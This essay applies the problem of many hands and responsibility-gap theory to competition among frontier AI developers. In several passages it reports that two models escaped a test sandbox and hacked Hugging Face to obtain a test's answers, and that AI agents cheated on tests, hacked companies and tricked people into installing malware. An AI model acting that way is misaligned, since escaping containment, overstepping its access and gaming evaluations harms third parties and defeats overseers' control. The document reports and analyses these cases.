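# The Problem of Many Hands in Frontier AI Development

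## The problem of many hands and the contest among AI developers

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a harm that many people helped to cause. It arises wherever large organisations do damage. When an oil rig explodes or a bank fails, an inquiry may find that dozens of people contributed but none did enough to be held responsible for all of the harm. The idea comes from the study of government, and writers on computing later adopted it.

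A version of the problem of many hands now arises among the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Leaders and staff at several of these companies say that AI could cause a catastrophe, but that no company can slow down alone because its rivals would carry on. If a catastrophe happened, each company could say that it had only kept pace with the others, and it is unclear who would be held accountable for the harm.

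### Thompson's account

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a modern state's policies, and in such different ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the result to any of them. In *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson complains that moral philosophers mostly missed this problem because they pictured the official as a "lonely leader" who gathers the facts, agonises and acts alone. They usually asked whether a politician may have to get "dirty hands" by doing in office what would be wrong in private life, which assumes we already know who is responsible. Thompson thinks the difficulty is one of principle, because even a full account of who signed what could leave unclear how much responsibility each official bears for the outcome.

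Thompson rejected the two usual answers. The hierarchical answer is to blame whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unsigned student notes on the article, links this view to the sociologist Max Weber and gives Thompson's main objection, that superiors have only imperfect control over their subordinates. The rule can therefore condemn people for things they could not have prevented. In practice, a leader who "takes responsibility" also usually suffers little for it, as Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, and the search for the people who made the decisions often stops there.

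The collective answer is to blame everyone, either by treating each member as equally at fault or by charging the organisation itself. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if only the organisation answers, its members are all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. An engineer who argued for more testing is then judged the same as the manager who rejected it. Thompson thinks some organisational liability, such as lawsuits or fines, is necessary, but objects to stopping there because individuals inside the organisation will bear many of the consequences anyway and will have to carry out any reform.

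Thompson preferred personal responsibility, which rests on two criteria:

- **Causal:** the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome.
- **Volitional:** the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

A person either meets the causal criterion or doesn't. The volitional criterion also admits of degrees, because people can be more or less able to know better or to act otherwise. The excuse "someone else would have done it" denies the causal claim, while "I didn't know" and "I had no choice" concern the volitional one. Thompson thinks many of these excuses fail on inspection, so we can assign more responsibility to individuals than people usually assume. There is also a practical argument for doing so, because people have less reason to take care if the blame they can expect is unrelated to what they did.

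The two answers that Thompson rejected fit a contest between companies no better than they fit a government department. Nobody heads the AI industry as a minister heads a ministry, and the industry is not an organisation that anyone can fine. Thompson's two criteria carry over more easily, but they apply most naturally to persons, and applying them to a company as such requires a further argument.

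### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" has at least three senses that matter here, and an incident from July 2026 helps to separate them. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, as Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

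People are causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it. Those who trained the models, those who built the test environment and those who decided to run the test are all causally responsible to some degree. So, in a weak sense, is whoever wrote the software with the flaw that the models exploited. Something is usually considered a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, so an outcome has a great many causes.

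Moral responsibility is narrower than causal responsibility. It concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew, what each could have done and what duties each had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) shows that most talk of responsibility for harm combines the two, but they can rank people differently. In Thompson's example, an oil executive's failures contributed less to a disaster than the actions of the workers on the rig. If those failures were a dereliction of duty, we may still rightly name the executive among the most important causes.

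Legal responsibility concerns who must pay, face a penalty or obey a court's order. Sometimes the organisation is the only feasible defendant, whatever its members deserve. A company could therefore owe damages for the breach at Hugging Face even if no individual at the company had done anything seriously wrong. Conversely, someone might deserve blame for a decision that no law forbade. The law may also divide compensation into proportionate shares, whereas Thompson notes that a moral judgement that one official is more at fault than another does not imply any such division.

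### The developers and the harms at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026, the American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (mainly through its Google DeepMind laboratory) and Meta. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Chinese developers are closing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

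Each of these companies has its own many-hands problem. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) traces it through the stages of developing a machine-learning system. One group frames the problem, developers train many candidate models and pick the "best" by a chosen measure, and commercial systems are then deployed and monitored. When the finished system does harm, the most visible cause may be far from the decision that mattered. The contest between companies adds a second many-hands problem, in which the contributors do not share an employer or a plan, or even want one another to succeed.

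Lawmakers have mostly worried about infrastructure. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws cite AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The sponsors warn that if researchers cannot prevent such behaviour, much of society's digital infrastructure and the essential systems that keep it running are at risk. A press release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, *STATEMENT* (2026), adds national security and biosecurity to these concerns.

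Researchers at the companies have a further fear, which Nolan breaks into two parts. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors and each generation builds the next one faster. The other is misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show up only once it has more autonomy. Together, they could lead people to hand control of AI research to systems whose aims they have misjudged. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP report, describes an outside safety ranking that put Anthropic first but found the industry as a whole failing to combat "existential" threats.

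These harms differ in how many companies contribute to them. Nobody disputes whose models broke into Hugging Face, so the people whose responsibility has to be sorted out are mainly at OpenAI. Responsibility would be much harder to trace for a disaster that resulted from the speed of the whole field, with each company cutting its testing a little shorter because the others had. "Race" here means a contest of that kind, in which each developer moves faster or takes more risk because the others do.

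### Why each company keeps going

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each has a reason not to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, analysed AI safety in these terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Careful development takes money and time. It may also mean giving up a profitable product or losing the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce talent and customers who find it hard to switch later. Market pressure only partly offsets these disincentives, because buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex system is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

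Two companies are enough to show the structure. Each can slow down or race. The numbers are only illustrative and show how good each result is for each company.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applies the term to the AI companies.

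How stuck the companies are depends on the payoffs in the table. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that defects alone, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. The last four are changes to entries in the table. For example, if the reward for racing while the other company slows fell from 4 to 2, each company would rather slow if the other did too, and trust would become decisive. If A thinks that B will slow with probability *p*, then slowing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. In this version, a company that keeps racing lacks assurance that its rival will slow, and a credible way to check on the rival could be enough to change its mind.

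Catastrophe changes the table more drastically. If the original numbers stay the same except that two companies racing at once cause a disaster worth −10 to each, A should slow even if B races, since 0 beats −10. If a single racing company is enough to cause the disaster for everyone, A gets −10 whatever it does when B races, and when B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and −10 by racing, so slowing is never the worse choice. A company that was sure racing would end in disaster would therefore not face a prisoner's dilemma. Its claim that it cannot slow alone makes sense only if disaster is a risk to be weighed against something else, such as the rewards of leading or the danger of leaving the lead to a less careful rival. Much of the argument about excuses depends on whether those judgements are honest and well founded.

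People who use the model sometimes forget its limits. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven by profit to study a bad case, and say they do not find this description plausible. They also assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, but concede that late entrants to a market often do better. The table leaves out the public, which would suffer much of the harm. A payoff can explain why a company might race, but it does not settle whether the people who run the company may be excused for doing so.

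### The statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. According to the statement, these companies believe that AI research may be close to automating itself. The employees see a real risk that capabilities will then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They add that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace AI development across the whole frontier.

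They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, but do not want a pause now.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signatories on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62, and the few others included staff of Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The total later reached 1,386. Nearly half of the first day's signatures came from one company, so the list is a poor guide to opinion across the industry. The seniority of some signatories is more informative. According to The Next Web, in *1,134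 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

The wording matters for questions of blame, because pressure comes in degrees and being under pressure to do something is different from being unable to do anything else. Press accounts have tended to blur this distinction. Axios, for instance, described the signatories as acknowledging that no laboratory can risk easing off alone, which is a stronger claim than the one they signed. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, gave the obvious reply, "They could just stop," which The Next Web quoted.

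Some evidence supports Sinofsky. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls, so an outside authority can also impose a delay. But both interruptions were brief and one was not voluntary, so it is hard to infer from them what a company would lose by holding back for a year while its rivals kept training.

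If the race ends in a catastrophe, an inquiry could go through the executives, engineers, investors and officials one at a time and give each the blame that Thompson's criteria allow. Thompson expects that in cases like this the harm will be greater than the sum of what individuals did wrong. The remainder may be a real gap in responsibility, a part of the harm for which nobody is to blame. But Thompson also separates being responsible for an outcome from being accountable for it, which means having to answer for it or face sanctions, and later argued that organisations should name people in advance to watch over and repair their own structures. No one now has that job for the race as a whole. If particular people in companies and governments could have created it and did not, the apparent gap may instead be their failure to design accountability, and they can be blamed for that.

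## What counts as a responsibility gap

Saying that nobody is responsible for a harm can mean that nobody deserves blame for it, that nobody has to pay for it, or that nobody had the job of preventing it. A race between AI developers might leave one of these gaps without the others. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, of Delft University of Technology, and several colleagues have developed a framework that distinguishes them.

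### Five senses of responsibility

In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, van de Poel distinguishes nine meanings of "responsible". Four only describe facts: a person may have caused something, have a task, be in charge, or be capable of acting responsibly. The other five are normative, which means that they evaluate someone or prescribe what someone should do. Three of these are backward-looking and usually concern something that has already happened:

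- Accountability is the obligation to account for one's actions and their outcomes.
- Blameworthiness means that it is appropriate to blame the person.
- Liability is the obligation to put a situation right or compensate for it.

The remaining two are forward-looking:

- Obligation is the duty to see to it that something is the case, such as that passengers travel safely.
- Virtue is the character trait of acting responsibly. People who have it take on obligations willingly and use judgement when these conflict.

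Having a task is different from having a moral obligation. Van de Poel's example is Adolf Eichmann, who had the task of getting Jews to the concentration camps efficiently. He had no moral obligation to do this and may have had an obligation to see that it did not happen.

A fatal accident in Texas shows how the senses of responsibility can apply to different people. *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) uses it to introduce the problem of many hands. In 1982, a television station commissioned a tower with an antenna. A firm called Antenna Engineering designed the antenna, and another, Riggers, lifted it into place in sections. Microwave baskets on the last section got in the way of the lifting cables. Riggers asked to remove them, but Antenna Engineering refused because it had been liable on an earlier job where the baskets were not reinstalled properly. Riggers then improvised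 an extension to the lifting point and asked Antenna Engineering to review the plan, but it refused again for fear of liability. The bolts on the extension broke and five people died.

Tests showed that the bolts were half as strong as they should have been. Their manufacturer settled a lawsuit, and the other two firms lost no money. But Riggers had underestimated the stress on the bolts by a factor of seven, so sound bolts would probably have broken too, unless the design had a very large safety margin. The manufacturer bore the liability, although the case for blaming Riggers looks at least as strong. Antenna Engineering broke no law or contract, but it could have helped, and it seems fair to ask it to explain why it did not.

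### The conditions for blame

Philosophers have written more about blameworthiness than about the other senses. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist (2013), in *Risk and Responsibility*, collect five conditions from this literature:

- Capacity: the person is a moral agent, able to reflect on consequences and choose deliberately.
- Causality: the person was somehow causally involved in the outcome.
- Knowledge: the person knew, or could reasonably have known, that the outcome would result and was undesirable.
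- Freedom: the person did not act under compulsion.
- Wrongdoing: the person did something wrong.

Thompson's causal criterion matches the causality condition, and the volitional criterion covers the knowledge and freedom conditions. Thompson has no separate criterion for capacity or wrongdoing.

Wrongdoing is often the hardest condition to settle when a harm began as a risk. If someone has already identified the risk, the people who take it usually know that harm might follow. But some risks are worth taking for their benefits, so taking one is not always wrong. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist describe two ways it can be wrong. Reckless people know that a risk is morally unacceptable and expose others to it anyway. Negligent people are unaware of an unacceptable risk that they should and could have known about. A developer that cut its testing after its own staff had shown that doing so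 was unacceptably dangerous might be reckless, whereas one that never looked for the danger might be negligent.

People can also do wrong by neglecting a forward-looking obligation. In van de Poel's example, a shipping company may deserve blame for a disaster because it failed to take precautions such as employing qualified staff and inspecting its ships. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility in synthetic biology, suggests that merely failing to achieve the outcome can break a moral obligation. That seems too strict. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, follow the political theorist Robert Goodin, for whom "seeing to it" that something happens has three parts. The responsible person makes sure some process will bring it about, checks from time to time that the process still works, and changes it if it doesn't. On this account, a company could meet its obligation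 and still have an accident.

The conditions also depend on one another. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, considers a farmer who plants a crop that turns out to be harmful. If the farmer could have known little about the crop's effects, it is hard to judge whether the harm was foreseeable, whether planting the crop was wrong, and even what caused what. Ignorance can therefore weaken the case for blame in several ways at once.

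Philosophers disagree about whether blame requires all five conditions. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist mention an alternative from the philosopher Michael Davis, which treats the conditions as reasons for holding someone responsible. If every condition is necessary, one good excuse removes all blame. If they are reasons, a person who contributed only a little and should have known slightly more may still deserve some blame, so responsibility gaps will be less common.

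The other senses demand less control than blame does. Van de Poel and Sand argue that we can fairly ask people to account for an outcome if we reasonably suspect that they had control over it. Suppose a man slaps the woman he is talking to. She may ask him to explain himself, even if it turns out that he had a seizure and is blameless. If the slap hurt her badly, he may also have to call a doctor once he has recovered. Forward-looking obligation normally requires only some influence over what happens next. Someone with an excuse that defeats blame may therefore still have a duty to explain, repair the damage or prevent a repetition.

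### Two definitions of the problem

In 2012, van de Poel and colleagues defined the problem of many hands as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic. In their 2015 book, they defined it as a situation in which we can reasonably hold a collective, but no individual, morally responsible for an outcome. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book then describes a version of the problem for each of the five senses of responsibility.

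The definitions can give different results. Suppose thousands of strangers leave a stadium through one narrow exit and someone dies in the crush, although nobody pushed hard. Under the 2012 definition, this is a problem of many hands if it is morally troubling that nobody was responsible, perhaps because someone should have been managing the exit. Under the 2015 definition, we would first have to show that the crowd as a whole can be responsible for something, which is doubtful because a crowd of strangers has no way of making decisions.

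Some philosophers define a responsibility gap without requiring that a collective be responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that others have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. In later work, they define a responsibility void as a situation in which several people's actions together lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. If nobody in the stadium was responsible for the crush, it would be a void whether or not we held the crowd itself responsible.

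"Responsibility gap" here means the situation described in the 2015 definition. For the AI race, this definition is more useful than the 2012 one because it makes explicit a claim that critics of the industry often take for granted, that the developers together are responsible for something. But it does not settle whether a gap matters, since we could find that a collective is responsible and no member is, and still not mind. Under the 2012 definition, we have to answer that question as well.

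The definition depends on what counts as a collective. The 2015 book allows three types, ranging from organised groups to people who merely ought to organise. To avoid any suspect notion of a group mind, it refers to collective aims, which exist in the minds of individuals but may have content that is "irreducibly collective". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this phrase has both a trivial and a much more robust reading, and that the book does not make clear which is intended. This is a serious objection to the definition. On the trivial reading, a collective aim is only a goal that takes several people to achieve, like moving a piano, and it is hard to see how the group could deserve blame that no member deserves. On a more robust reading, the group has something that its members lack, but the book would then have to explain what that is.

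Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist also separate two problems that can look alike from outside. The epistemic problem arises when we don't know who did what but could find out through a better inquiry. The normative problem arises when we know who did what but still can't find anyone it would be fair to hold responsible. Only the normative problem is a responsibility gap. A company that keeps poor records can make the epistemic problem worse and then present it as a normative one.

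### When a gap is a moral problem

On the 2012 account, whether a gap is morally problematic depends on why we want to distribute responsibility. The reasons vary with the sense of "responsibility" being used. In Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, van de Poel mentions justice for victims and deterring people from doing the same thing again. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist put more weight on prevention.

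The first consideration is justice for victims. If victims mainly need money, a gap in blame may do them little harm, because insurance or a public fund can pay them without anyone being at fault. If they want a wrongdoer to admit the wrong, money is a poor substitute. But a gap in blame also means that no individual wronged them in a way that calls for such an admission. An apology from the organisation might still be appropriate, which is one reason to care whether the collective is responsible.

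A gap in blame weakens deterrence, because contributors can expect to go unblamed. But the threat of blame can make people less helpful, as it did when Antenna Engineering refused to review the plan that killed five people. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist suggest that a society obsessed with finding culprits leads people and organisations to avoid responsibility, a result they describe with the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "organized irresponsibility". Blaming more people to close a gap may therefore not make anyone safer.

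A gap in forward-looking obligation is harder to tolerate. If people could prevent a disaster together but nobody has a duty to see that they do, the disaster may happen. Filling this gap requires deciding who should act, but not finding anyone guilty. The 2015 book suggests that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could give the duty to whoever is best placed to carry it out, or adopt another principle for distributing duties.

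The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects both suggestions as accounts of consequentialism. The person best placed to prevent one harm might do more good by working on something else, and consequentialists can adopt a different principle only as a rule of thumb that they expect to produce better results. The reviewer is also sceptical of the book's later proposal to let the people involved work out a fair procedure for sharing responsibilities. The proposal relies on John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral theories agree on a conclusion for different reasons. The reviewer replies that their views may not overlap, or may overlap only on points that do not settle the case. These criticisms do not affect the five senses of responsibility, but they cast doubt on how much the framework helps in choosing who should bear a duty that nobody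 has yet accepted.

### Climate change as an example

Van de Poel and colleagues use climate change as their main example. In *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change*, Piazza (2021) notes that ethicists have analysed climate change as a problem of many hands, while economists have analysed it as a tragedy of the commons, in which people exhaust a shared resource because it is rational for each of them to keep using it.

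An ordinary person who drives to work meets some of the conditions for blame more clearly than others. Most drivers have the capacity to act responsibly. They have some freedom to drive less, though this may be hard for those who live far from public transport. Many now know that emissions cause warming, but this varies, and *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* accepts that ignorance plausibly excuses people who could not have known what their actions would bring about. The causal condition is harder to apply because the driver's contribution is real but tiny, and it is unclear what moral responsibility follows from it.

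Wrongdoing is the most disputed condition. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist report the philosopher Baylor Johnson's argument that people in a tragedy of the commons have no moral duty to limit their own use until there is a collective agreement. If so, the driver has done nothing wrong and does not deserve blame for the result. But Braham and van Hees think individuals are blameworthy. Others hold that governments, not individuals, are responsible.

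Van de Poel and Sand think it obvious that we are at least collectively responsible for climate change, but "eccentric" to hold each person responsible for all of it, since no individual controls the whole. This resembles a responsibility gap. They add that individuals still have obligations, such as seeing to it that countries agree to reduce emissions. A person who could help bring about an agreement but does not try may therefore have done something wrong, even if driving to work was not wrong. That person would be to blame for failing to seek an agreement, but not for the whole of global warming.

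An article in E-International Relations argues that the 2012 paper concludes that nobody is responsible, and that this conclusion leads to paralysis. The objection would be strong if van de Poel and colleagues denied responsibility in every sense. But people can accept that no individual is to blame for climate change and still think that many individuals have a duty to act. The conclusion might also be true even if believing it discouraged people.

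There are also several ways to share the duty to act, which differ in how much they depend on the past. Under the polluter pays principle, whoever caused the pollution should bear the cost. Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", all countries share the duty, but developed countries have more of it because they have emitted more. The ability to pay principle gives more of the duty to those with more resources, whatever they did. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist think this can be reasonable for a danger as large as climate change, though not for every risk. The ability to pay principle would let us assign duties before settling who is to blame.

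### What a group can know when its members do not

A responsibility gap requires a difference between the collective and its members, such as a difference in knowledge. Van de Poel told Quartz that a harm may be foreseeable at the collective level even though none of the individuals could reasonably foresee it. In that case, only the collective meets the knowledge condition.

Suppose, for example, that an AI model does something dangerous in one of every thousand test runs. Ten teams at the same company each run 300 tests and do not share their results. Each team has about a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour at all, and a team that sees it once may dismiss it as a glitch. Across all 3,000 runs, however, the behaviour should appear about three times, with a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Each team could reasonably believe that the model was safe, even though the company as a whole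 had evidence that it was not.

If the company had a routine for combining the ten teams' results, or could easily have set one up, it makes sense to say that the company could reasonably have known. But if a manager was responsible for collecting the results and neglected to, that manager could have known too, and there may be no gap. The gap is clearest when nobody had the task and nobody could have been expected to see the need for it. Combining the results would be harder if the ten teams were ten rival companies, because rivals may not want to share their results.

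The Quartz article concludes that employees who are not individually responsible may be "entirely blameworthy" as a group. This goes further than van de Poel's point allows, because knowledge is only one of the five conditions. A group that could have foreseen a harm might still not have caused any of it, or might have taken a reasonable risk.

### The questions for competing developers

Suppose the race leads several frontier developers to cut back on safety testing, and a disaster follows that fuller testing would probably have prevented. For each sense of responsibility, the table lists the questions we would need to ask about individuals and about the developers as a group.

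| Sense | About each person or company | About the developers together |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Who has to explain the decision to cut testing, and to whom? | Do the developers owe a joint explanation of how they came to set one another's pace? |
| Blameworthiness | Did anyone do wrong, knowing or able to know the danger and free to act differently? | Can we fairly blame the developers for the race as a whole? |
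| Liability | Who has to compensate the victims or repair the damage? | Do the developers owe compensation jointly if nobody can trace the harm to one of them? |
| Obligation | Who had a duty to keep the testing adequate? | Did the developers have a duty to agree on limits? |
| Virtue | Did anyone take on the problem without waiting for an instruction? | Did the industry's habits encourage people to do so? |

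A responsibility gap exists, in a given sense of "responsible", if the developers together are responsible in that sense and no individual is. An "individual" can be an employee within a company or one company among several, so the gap could arise at two levels. A company might be to blame for cutting its tests even though no employee is, or an executive might be to blame for a particular decision even though nobody is to blame for the race between companies.

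Climate change is an imperfect guide to the answers. Billions of people drive cars, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A frontier developer can therefore hardly call its contribution tiny the way a driver can. Its leaders are also better placed than a driver to negotiate with the other contributors.

### Unpredictable machines and diffusion of responsibility

In writing about AI, "responsibility gap" often refers to a different problem, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) explains that the problem rests on the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. A driver who maintains a car properly is not to blame if a wheel comes off without warning. Matthias argued that the people who design, own or use a learning machine may be in a similar position, because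 the machine's behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict. Blaming the machine makes little sense either, so nobody would be to blame for the harm it does. Several philosophers deny that such gaps exist.

Matthias's gap can arise even when one person builds and uses a learning machine alone. A many-hands gap can arise even when a group builds something entirely predictable, such as a bridge. Imagining that one person had made all the human decisions helps distinguish the two. If it would still be unfair to blame that person because the machine was unpredictable, the gap is Matthias's. If the difficulty disappears, it came from the number of people involved.

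Both problems could arise in one incident. After the breach at Hugging Face, someone at OpenAI might have argued that nobody could have predicted what the models would do, or that too many people had worked on them for any one person to be at fault. Whether the first excuse holds depends on what the company knew about its models and how well it had tested them, while the second depends on how it had divided up the work.

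The literature on AI describes other gaps that partly overlap with van de Poel's five senses of responsibility. Kneer and Christen report a classification by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, which separates Matthias's gap in blame from gaps in moral accountability and in public accountability. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision. A fourth gap, the "active responsibility gap", arises when the people who design or use AI are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

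People may still look for someone to punish when nobody is to blame. John Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and warns that it could lead to scapegoating. Kneer and Christen asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, flown either by a human or by an AI system. They judged the bombing about equally wrong in both cases, so people can think something wrong has happened without a human pilot to blame. This fits Danaher's worry but does not show that scapegoating will follow.

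Diffusion of responsibility is a psychological effect in which people feel less responsible, and may do less, when others could act instead. Doorn describes how it can arise in research and development networks, which often lack a strict hierarchy or clear division of tasks. Important work can go undone because everyone expects someone else to do it. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* notes that people tend to play down the ethical implications of their actions when several others are involved.

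How responsible people feel is a poor guide to how responsible they are. If ten engineers notice a fault and each assumes that another will report it, they may all feel only slightly responsible, yet each may be fully to blame for keeping quiet. This would be diffusion of responsibility without a gap. Conversely, a conscientious engineer may feel guilty about a harm for which nobody is to blame. When an employee of an AI company says that the pace of the race is out of their hands, that is some evidence of how responsible they feel, but we would need to know what they could have done to tell whether there is a gap.

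## Whether rival developers form a group, and whether they must become one

The race leaves a responsibility gap, in the sense of van de Poel's 2015 book, only if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their rivals form a collective that can be responsible. That looks doubtful, since they compete and nobody is in charge of them all. But people who ought to have formed a group may be responsible for failing to, and this could be true of the developers.

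### Three types of collective

Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish three types of collective in their 2015 book:

- An organised group, such as a company or a ministry, has a structure for making decisions.
- A collective involved in joint action pursues a shared aim, with or without a formal structure. Neighbours who search a wood for a missing child are an example.
- An occasional collection has no shared aim, but we can reasonably expect its members to organise or act jointly "to avoid harm or to do good", in the words that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes from the book.

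The passengers in a railway carriage are usually not a collective. If one of them collapses and it takes three people to lift him, the others become an occasional collection, because we can now expect them to act together. Whether people are an occasional collection therefore depends partly on a moral judgement. It would be circular to argue that AI developers ought to organise because they are an occasional collection, since calling them one already assumes that they ought to organise.

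The book's case study of an occasional collection is a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations, the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community. The collection resembles the AI industry in that many of its members were organisations with their own interests.

### When a group is an agent

Deciding whether a group of any of these types is fit to be blamed requires a further test. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, offers one that builds on joint work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. Any agent has beliefs and goals, and acts on its beliefs to pursue its goals. To be fit to be held responsible, it must also be able to make moral judgements and be guided by them, have reasonable access to the information it needs to judge its choices, and have enough freedom and control to make those choices. Nothing in the test is specific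 to human beings, so a group could pass it.

| Condition | A single frontier developer | The developers together |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Test results and risk reports inform the company's decisions | Each developer has its own findings, and nobody has the job of combining them |
| Goals | The board and executives set aims that outlast any one employee | They share a market, but each wants to lead it |
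| Action | The company can train, delay or withdraw a model | They have no procedure for deciding what to do |
| Moral judgement | The company can adopt a safety policy and follow it | Nobody can adopt a policy on behalf of all of them |
| Information | The company can run tests and bring in outside evaluators | Rivals hold the information separately and keep much of it secret |
| Freedom and control | The company sets its own training schedule, though under pressure from rivals | They could slow down together only if the members first agreed to |

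A company can meet all these conditions. For instance, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. List's test requires only the capacity to make such a judgement and act on it. A company with executives, a board and control over its own computers has that capacity, even if we doubt that Anthropic would really stop.

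List illustrates why this matters with Pettit's example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. If only individuals can be responsible, we may have to treat part of the disaster as something nobody is responsible for, like bad weather. If the company was an agent, we can blame it for neglecting safety, even if each employee was only a little careless. The same would apply to an AI developer whose testing was slack in many small ways.

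Some philosophers deny that collectives can be morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes R. S. Downie, who held that collectives have no moral faults because they make no moral choices, and cites Matthew Baddorf's argument that they cannot be accountable because they are not conscious. List's test will not persuade someone who thinks blame requires consciousness, since a group could pass it without feeling anything. However, such a sceptic must also give up the 2015 definition of a gap, which requires a collective to be responsible when its members are not. The sceptic could still say that a harm had occurred for which nobody deserved enough blame.

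The industry as a whole fails the test, as the crowd leaving the stadium would. It has no beliefs or goals beyond those of its members, and it has no way of acting. List warns against concluding that some group must be responsible just because blaming only individuals might leave a gap, even an undesirable one. There may simply be less blame to assign than we would like. So the size of a possible AI disaster is no evidence that the industry is the kind of thing that could be blamed for it.

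### Acting together and reacting to one another

People can also act together without forming an agent. If the developers did this, they would be van de Poel's second type of collective. Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, contrast shared action with strategic interaction, in which people only take account of what others are likely to do. Two friends on a walk are acting together, but two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not, even if each adjusts their steps to avoid the other.

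Blomberg and Hindriks rely on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention. Roughly, two people share an intention to rob a bank if each intends that they rob it by acting on both their intentions and on plans that fit together, and both know this. Neither can then rationally plan to trick or force the other into it. Bratman's account does not require a group mind, because all the intentions belong to individuals.

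Blomberg and Hindriks then compare two robberies. In the first, two people agree to rob a bank, and one threatens the tellers while the other takes the customers' jewellery and phones. In the second, two strangers have been watching the same bank, one planning to take the money behind the counter and the other to rob the customers. Each thinks it too risky to act alone, but has worked out the other's plan and expects the other to follow. They go in at the same time without ever having spoken. Blomberg and Hindriks argue that in both cases each robber is responsible for the whole outcome, because even the strangers knew that their actions depended on each other and knowingly brought about both thefts. People can therefore be responsible for what they jointly cause without sharing an intention.

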